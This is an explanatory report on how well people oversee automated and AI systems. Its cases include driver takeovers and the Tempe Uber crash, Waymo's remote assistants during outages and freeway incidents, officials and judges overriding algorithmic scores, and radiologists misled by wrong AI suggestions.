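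Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars on real roads. They excluded those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and studied 6,206 others. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the system disengaged. The study's model of human braking also linked takeovers to the automated car closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would have allowed. Many of these drivers were evidently paying attention and stepped in on their own judgement.

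The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to a collision at current speeds was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this time reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. The drivers didn't necessarily make matters worse, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But a safety assessment should continue past the driver's first touch of the pedal. The data include only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often drivers failed to notice that they needed to take over.

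Driver monitoring is meant to reduce those failures. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged and alerting them when they are not. A European Union law adopted in 2019 required that, from July 2026, all new cars have a system that warns distracted drivers. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimed when an operator had looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who then watched the video. Uber also went back to having two people in each car.

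If the car in Tempe had sounded a chime whenever the operator looked away for three seconds, the last chime would have come about three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to brake fully by about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so the operator would have had about one second to look up, see the woman and react. That would probably have been too short to avoid the collision, although the car might have hit the woman at a lower speed.

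The chime would have been more useful earlier. In the about three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. A supervisor who received a report of each long look could have phoned her or ended the trip. This kind of monitoring is most useful for changing how people do the job, and it depends on somebody acting on the reports.

### Who took the blame

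The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian for crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

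In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of outcome after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argued that even a person with little control over what an automated system does can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

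The argument fits Tempe only in part, because the operator had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. But she had no say in the decisions to suppress emergency braking, switch off Volvo's system or remove the second person from the car. The pedestrian might have survived if Uber had decided any one of these differently. The people who made those decisions faced no charges.

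A person's sense of responsibility may also depend on having a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated their own moral responsibility.

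Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups, so a choice between two actions was enough to preserve the feeling. Participants with one action also decided faster and more accurately, while accuracy did not differ among the other groups. In this experiment, the AI system improved people's performance only when it left them no real choice. Participants with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues regard this option as a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone.

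The participants were mostly inexperienced, and no real drone crashed. The experiment also measured only how responsible the overseers felt, whereas Elish's argument is about how others assign blame. Someone who could only approve a machine's recommendation might feel hardly responsible for the result, but a court or an employer might still hold them accountable.

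## Waymo's remote assistants: a few people and many cars

Uber paid one person to watch one car. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nobody in the driver's seat and nobody assigned to watch each car remotely. Its *remote assistants* answer a question when a car sends one, then move on to a question from another car. They therefore don't have to do the prolonged monitoring that failed in Tempe. But the system works only if the cars send questions when they need help and someone is free to answer.

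### What the assistants do

Waymo described its remote assistants' job in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with replies from other companies. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. For the easiest requests, the assistant checks whether a car is occupied or clean. For harder ones, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

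Waymo's assistants do not steer or brake, though one tool moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo also has a senior team in the United States that deals with collisions, police and towing.

Because the car sends a specific question, the assistant doesn't have to stay alert for a rare event. Assistants can also log out when tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. Their main difficulty is joining each situation partway through. Biondi and colleagues found that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task, whereas Waymo says its exchanges typically last only seconds. A few seconds are enough to see whether a seat is empty, but perhaps not to work out what a police officer at a junction wants the car to do.

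### What Waymo has disclosed

The letter gives most of the public figures on Waymo's staffing.

| Subject | Waymo's figure, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty at any time | About 70 |
| Fleet | Over 3,000 cars in six US cities |
| Use | Over 400,000 trips and 4 million miles a week |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of the assistants in each country |
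| Median one-way transmission delay | 150 milliseconds for US centres, 250 for those abroad |
| Average time from request to advice | "A matter of seconds" |
| Licence | A driving licence; those in the Philippines need a Philippine one |
| Training | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |

By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure, so the only sensible ratio comes from the February numbers, about 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars driving per assistant was lower, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

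These figures support Waymo's statement that the assistants are not remote drivers. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, so each of the 70 assistants would have to drive at 340 mph to cover that distance. Even if the assistants did nothing but answer questions, they could spend an average of only about 1 minute and 45 seconds on each trip.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, which none of the other six companies in the investigation does. It objects to the longer transmission delay and to the assistants' lack of a US driving licence. The delay is probably the weaker objection. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An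 extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds. A licence is a test of capacity, and Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules. Comparing the error rates of US and overseas assistants would show whether this training is enough, but Waymo has not published them.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its assistants intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to using the raw count, but the company could instead publish how often a car has to wait for an answer.

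### How many cars one person can serve

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one operator can serve without neglecting any. The usual formula is

fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

Here N is the time a machine runs unattended and I is the time each intervention takes. While the operator helps one machine for I minutes, the others must run unattended. The operator can then help N ÷ I of them before the first machine needs help again.

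Suppose a small taxi company's cars each drive for 29.5 minutes between questions, and each answer takes half a minute. The fan-out is 29.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 60 cars per assistant. Ten assistants could apparently support 600 cars, so the company feels safe running 400.

The formula assumes that the cars take turns neatly. In practice two cars may need help at once, and one of them has to wait. A more cautious version counts the waiting time, W, as part of each intervention:

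fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1

If cars wait half a minute on average, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 30. An assistant could still answer questions from 60 cars, but more of those cars would be stopped in traffic.

Sharing the assistants between all the cars keeps waits short on an ordinary day. If questions arrive independently and answers vary randomly in length, a car waits nearly 50 seconds on average for an assistant who handles 40 cars alone. When ten assistants share 400 cars, the average wait falls to under two seconds, although each assistant has just as much work. Waymo's assistants also work from a shared pool.

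The pool helps because cars usually need assistance at different times. Suppose a problem affects the whole fleet, so that each car drives for only 9.5 minutes before it stops and sends a question. If no car had to wait for a free assistant, the 400 cars would send 40 questions a minute, but the ten assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until so many cars are stopped that the rest send only 20 questions a minute. By then, about 190 cars are driving, 10 are getting an answer and 200 are in the queue, and each car waits ten minutes for an assistant.

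If this lasts for an hour and the rest of the day is normal, the company's average over 24 hours is at most 14.4 questions a minute, or 72% of what its assistants can answer. A manager who looked only at the daily average would see no shortage of staff. The company would need more than 20 assistants to keep up during that hour, and on a normal day they would be idle about two-thirds of the time. It could also run fewer cars or program them to send fewer questions. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary.

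### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

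For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. During the eleven hours, its cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions in the area, including stops in ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the others.

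The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings probably involved no long wait. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency workers, and one response to the city took almost an hour. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for its fleet.

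The assistants were central to this failure, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they did their work badly. A fresh and equally skilled person would have joined the same overloaded team, so the problem was a lack of opportunity. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called what happened an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

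It also complicates Waymo's account of assistants as mere advisers. For many questions, the car carries on and usually finds its own answer. But at some unlit traffic signals, it stayed where it was until an assistant replied. Assistants don't steer the car, but they have considerable influence over it when it waits in the middle of a junction for their reply.

Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the imaginary company, this would be like raising N back towards 29.5 minutes. Reducing requests is cheaper than employing people for a rare emergency, and probably more effective. But it removes some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well without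 them.

Answering questions one at a time may also be inefficient in a jam. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps the car at the back first achieves nothing, because the car still can't move. Someone has to see the whole street and decide which car should move first.

### Wrong answers

An assistant's quick answer can also be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The senator's report cites this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

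One case can't show how often this happens, but it points to a limit of the safeguard. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as in the video with the cyclist. Checking an answer is harder when the car requested help because its software was uncertain, since software that could reliably detect a wrong answer would have had little need for help.

Other Waymo cars have passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that federal regulators are examining whether a software update failed to fix this, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was in place. The assistant's mistake explains only one of the incidents.

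### Closed freeways and questions that may never have come

The freeway incidents that led to California's ban began months earlier. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes six times Waymo cars entered planned construction zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reported that a passenger's car on Highway 101 that month went through the cones and then sped up.

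Waymo attributed the entries to its driving software, which failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The remedy also let assistants do more once a car had entered a construction zone, though the recall report doesn't specify what.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that in one case three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting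 on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

The department based the ban on the cars repeatedly entering places where construction crews were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Neither the department nor Waymo appears to have said whether remote assistants were involved in the November incidents, so we can't tell whether the cars sent no request, sent one too late, or received poor advice.

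Waymo's explanation of the spring incidents makes the first possibility plausible for at least some of them. A car that does not recognise a closure would not send a question about it, and Waymo's assistants do not watch for mistakes. Even a prompt request may not help much on a freeway. At 60 mph, a car covers nearly 900 feet (270 m) in the ten seconds that an assistant might need to understand the picture and reply.

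Having people watch every car would recreate the job that failed in Tempe, this time for thousands of cars. Someone who watches the whole fleet might do better. Five cars made similar mistakes in Phoenix on one day, and seven did in the Bay Area on another. If the first car's entry had triggered an alert, a person could have closed that stretch of road to the other cars, provided they were far enough behind. This job would differ from responding to individual cars' requests for guidance and would be closer to what Waymo's new alert for dark signals does.

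The second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. The reported cause does not involve an assistant.

### What the crash record shows

Despite these failures, Waymo has a very good crash record. In its February letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a later company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

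Assistants probably contribute little directly to this safety record. A driver about to hit something has a second or two to brake, and advice from an assistant takes longer than that. Waymo says it did not design the requests to prevent collisions. A fleet that depended on urgent human help could hardly have achieved this record with about 70 people on duty, so the record is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely need such help, which matters more for safety than how fast assistants reply.

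The crash record is much weaker evidence about the assistants. It covers the cars and the people together, so it can't show how many crashes there would have been without any assistance. Some answers may prevent crashes indirectly, for example by getting a car out of an awkward position before anyone runs into it. The record also doesn't show how many answers were wrong, because a wrong answer usually doesn't cause an injury, even when it leads a car to break the law, as with the one that passed the school bus.

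A crash rate also doesn't count an ambulance stuck behind a stationary taxi. And one bad evening hardly changes an average over 127 million miles, which is the same weakness as in the imaginary company's average over 24 hours.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents that Rivers counts. But even if one in five such incidents led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven. The lack of injuries so far is reassuring about the cars' ability to avoid obstacles, but eleven incidents are too few to show that construction workers were safe.

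Waymo has some useful evidence, since it measures its assistants' accuracy and speed and keeps a record of every exchange. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice for training and procedures. Such an audit can establish that assistants receive suitable training, but the power cut that December still overwhelmed them. A staffing test would send the assistants several times their normal number of requests, include some questions with known answers, and record errors and the longest waits.

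## Officials and recruiters who may overrule a computer's recommendation

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's assistants received more questions than they could answer. An official reviewing a benefits file or a recruiter comparing two applications usually has more time, and has the formal right to reject the computer's recommendation. Lawmakers count on that right to protect people from errors and discrimination, but it does so only if employees use it when the computer is wrong, and for good reasons.

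### An experiment with hiring and lending

The largest study of this question in this report is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Before that, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300 and which they could repay in full, in part or not at all. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants. The recruiters chose whom to hire for the sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education,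 income and interview score.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without help. Another 477 saw grades from a system that used gender and nationality, and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The other 474 saw grades from a "fair" system that left out both. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which system they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

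The researchers expected people to follow the fair system more often, but participants followed both equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If participants followed the grades in some choices and picked at random in the rest, they followed the grades in about one choice in ten.

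These professionals were willing to disagree with a computer, but they did so about as often when it was fair as when it was biased. Their disagreement also cost them money. The last column of the table below converts the difference in performance into euros at the experiment's exchange rate.

| Task and system | Applicants people chose | Applicants with the better grade | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
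| Lending, discriminatory | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points | €0.33 |
| Hiring, discriminatory | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |

People without a computer's help did about as well as those who had it, and no better than if they had picked applicants at random. The table probably overstates how well the two systems perform, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same applicants.

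The grades had some influence on who got the job or the loan. Without them, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not change the bias by nationality. The discriminatory system made people less likely to choose Italians, but accounts of its effect on gender bias differ. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that it produced discrimination against women overall. The detailed analysis in the JRC report finds that it reduced the overall bias against men and, among male participants, reversed it into a bias against women.

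Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But the preferences participants had stated beforehand predicted their choices about equally well with the fair system, the discriminatory one and no system. This suggests that most people chose as they would have anyway. The outcome for a rejected applicant is the same, but a person who barely took in the advice needs a different remedy from one who deliberately worked around it.

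### Company interests and personal values

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. When asked about conflicts between the two, they generally put the company's aims ahead of fairness. One finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy, and saw representing their employer's view as part of the job.

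They also said they could judge individual circumstances better than the software, especially "soft" qualities that come out in an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A banker eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, and the finance staff in particular said such experience would affect how much they trusted a system.

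People's accounts of their own decisions may not match what they do. In the main experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. Participants also rated the discriminatory system just as fair as the other one, although the researchers had told them how each worked. The 13 interviewees were also volunteers. Their remarks about company loyalty are plausible and consistent with the volume targets at Robodebt, but the experiment had no employer whose interests participants could put first.

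### Poland's unemployed and the computer's category

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a system in job centres that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from a computer-based interview. When a question was open, such as what the main obstacle to finding work was, the clerk had to match the person's answer to one of 22 fixed options.

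According to the HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and left them without a right of appeal.

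AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks could reject the computer's profile, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Of 1,000 people, about 330 would have been in the third profile, and at least 320 would have stayed there even if clerks had used every override to move someone out of it.

Many local job centres were dissatisfied with the system even though their staff rarely overrode it. In a government evaluation, 44% of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch attributes the few overrides mainly to lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The OECD reports that each career counsellor in a Polish labour office had an average of 863 clients in 2014. Twenty minutes with each would take seven working weeks. HIIG also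 notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

The 1% figure may understate how much clerks decided for themselves. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied between offices, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the client's expectations. A clerk who picked a different one of the 22 options could have changed the result without overriding it. That would have helped some people, but it would have been invisible to managers checking the override statistics and to anyone looking for faults in the scoring rules.

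Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out which data the system used, the government decided to scrap it by December 2019. *How Context Matters* identifies four kinds of influence on the clerks' oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed the way people think when they rely on a computer too much, but a Polish clerk could think clearly and still decide to accept the profile.

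### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their computer far more often. They answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide which ones to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised hundreds of pieces of official data as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

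Some of the scores were wrong because the tool calculated them from incomplete information. A fault in the database queries returned zeros where a family had a history with the authorities. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 sets of allegations from before and after the tool's introduction.

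| Calls | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 on screen | About 30% |

Staff were especially good at correcting scores that were too low. When a family should have had the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to send the call for investigation whatever score appeared on the screen, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. More than half of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory still led to an investigation, though some of those may have deserved one for other reasons.

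Staff changed which calls they investigated after the tool was introduced. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score warranted the mandatory label. This suggests they were not simply ignoring the tool, which would also have made them appear to correct its mistakes. They seem to have considered the score alongside the other evidence.

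The corrected score was still only a prediction, so a worwho agreed with it was not necessarily right. The investigations provide a partial check. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The same check is not possible for families that staff decided not to investigate.

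### Why clerks accepted what call workers questioned

These settings differed in several ways at once.

| | JRC experiment | Poland | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went against the advice | About 45%, when it was strongest | Just under 1% | 34% of mandatory labels |
| Workload | 12 pairs of applicants | 863 clients per counsellor in 2014 | Time to inspect the records |
| Information the computer lacked | None | Anything outside the fixed answers | The call, and the correct records |
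| Hurdle to an override | None | Restrictive rules | A supervisor's approval |
| Risk to the employee | Loss of less than €1 | Trouble with supervisors later | Not reported |

The percentages measure different things, because a recruiter who ignores the grades still agrees with them half the time by chance. But the gap between 1% and 34% is too large for this difference to explain.

The quality of an override probably depends most on access to other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the allegation and look up the family's real history, and that they had learned to do so before the tool existed. They did not test either explanation. New workers who have always had a score may read the records less carefully, a form of deskilling. In the JRC experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the computer the same information. The experiment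 therefore can't show how well recruiters would do after meeting the applicants, which participants thought gave them their advantage.

Having to justify an override had less effect than one might expect. Allegheny's staff had to persuade a supervisor, yet they closed a third of the calls labelled mandatory. Polish clerks had the formal right to reject a profile but rarely did. The timing of the justification may explain part of the difference. Allegheny's staff shared responsibility once a supervisor had approved the decision, while Polish clerks had to worry that they might be questioned months later.

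Call workers also had a practical reason to disagree with the computer's recommendation. The county investigates as many families as its resources allow, so each needless investigation takes time from another child. A Polish clerk gained nothing by correcting a profile. Accepting the profile was quick, and the client had little means of challenging it.

People's fear of making a particular error may also affect which mistakes they correct. Call workers were best at correcting scores that were too low, which could have left a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. This compares only two places, and fear is a guess at the reason for the pattern.

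### Judges who disagree more often about some defendants

Many American judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges have more independence than clerks or call workers, and they often override the score's recommendation. In one trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. Other recent studies in the review also found frequent overrides.

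Kentucky introduced a risk score to reform its bail system. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. The research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found two causes: judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely, and individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

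Suppose a score recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants who pose the same low risk, and judges refuse to release 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The overrides create a racial disparity that was not in the recommendations. Each refusal may come with a sensible reason, so someone has to compare overrides across many cases to find the disparity.

In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. But they also often overrode the score when following it would have lengthened young people's sentences, which many people would welcome. Banning overrides to stop the racial bias would have made those sentences longer.

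Judges can also be biased without overriding a recommendation. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimated that judges wrongly detained 39.7% of white and 51.4% of Black defendants. These are model estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They cover all decisions, including those where the judge agreed with the score, so they don't show how much of the racial gap came from overrides.

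Most of the Kentucky and Virginia evidence is several years old. *Man and machine* is newer and gives a less one-sided picture, finding that some judges do better than the algorithm. Judges who did worse were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address does little to predict whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. This suggests that a court could show each judge which facts they give too much weight, which would be a more precise remedy than telling judges to follow the score.

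There is less evidence on recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together remain scarce. The JRC experiment used a fairly simple statistical model and artificial tasks, so its 55% is not a reliable estimate of how often recruiters follow the AI tools they use now.

### Rewards, approval and blame

Among the influences on willingness in these cases, fear of blame is the most clearly linked to people accepting advice they distrusted. The evidence comes from one system in one country, where lack of time was a bigger reason. Lack of time is a problem of opportunity, so if an employer had reassured the clerks without reducing their caseload, it might not have increased overrides much.

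Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides for bias and let users explain their reasons. This is sensible given what happened in Kentucky, but it could recreate the problem seen in Poland. If managers examine only the cases where staff disagree with the computer, agreeing becomes the safe choice. Managers could avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of the cases where staff accepted its advice and asking the same questions, so that staff have to explain accepting bad advice as well as rejecting good advice. None of the settings discussed here included such a review.

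The effect of requiring a supervisor's approval is harder to judge. Investigations of high-risk calls in Allegheny rose when the rule began, but the score was introduced at the same time, and either could have caused the increase. Comparing families with removal scores of 17 and 18 would help to separate the rule's effect from the score's, because their predicted risk is almost the same and only those with 18 need approval. The county's experience does show that staff can keep disagreeing with the score under such a rule, at least where supervisors are willing to approve.

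Money and warnings had little effect on whether participants in the JRC experiment followed the system's advice. Participants gave up some of their pay by ignoring good advice, and telling them plainly that the system might lead them to discriminate did not make them follow it less. The sums were under a euro, though, and a recruiter whose bonus or promotion depends on the result may behave differently. The finding about warnings comes from a single experiment, in which the applicants stood to lose a few euros rather than a job.

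Staff may also accept a computer's prediction and still not do what their employer hoped. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, to shift effort towards those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed how they worked, but not in the intended way. An agency that counted only how often its staff agreed with the predictions would have missed this.

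## Doctors who work with diagnostic AI

Poland's job-centre clerks had hundreds of clients each and some reason to fear overruling the computer. Doctors who interpret medical images are usually better placed to oversee software. They have years of specialist training, see the same images as the software, and have a strong incentive to find disease. Even so, wrong advice from an AI system can make them less accurate, and there is some evidence that regular use makes them worse at working without it.

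### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is now mainly of historical interest, because it used no real AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign to probably cancerous. They also saw a category that a new AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For the next 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

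| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong but hardly mattered when it was right. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion and about 71% for a very experienced radiologist.

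All three groups did much worse when the suggestions were wrong, so a fresh, equally skilled reader would probably have failed too. By that test, the problem lies largely in how the advice was delivered, not in the readers' diligence.

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the gap comes from right suggestions helping the readers. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The results are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead skilled readers, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in a hospital.

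### Newer tests

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks falsely flagged harmless features that resembled an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Without AI, inexperienced readers rated such cases as normal 19 times out of 30, but with the false marks they did so only 7 times. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammogram study, though each group made only 30 of these ratings in each condition.

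AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. These errors are harder to notice than false marks because nothing prompts the doctor to look again. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary screening.

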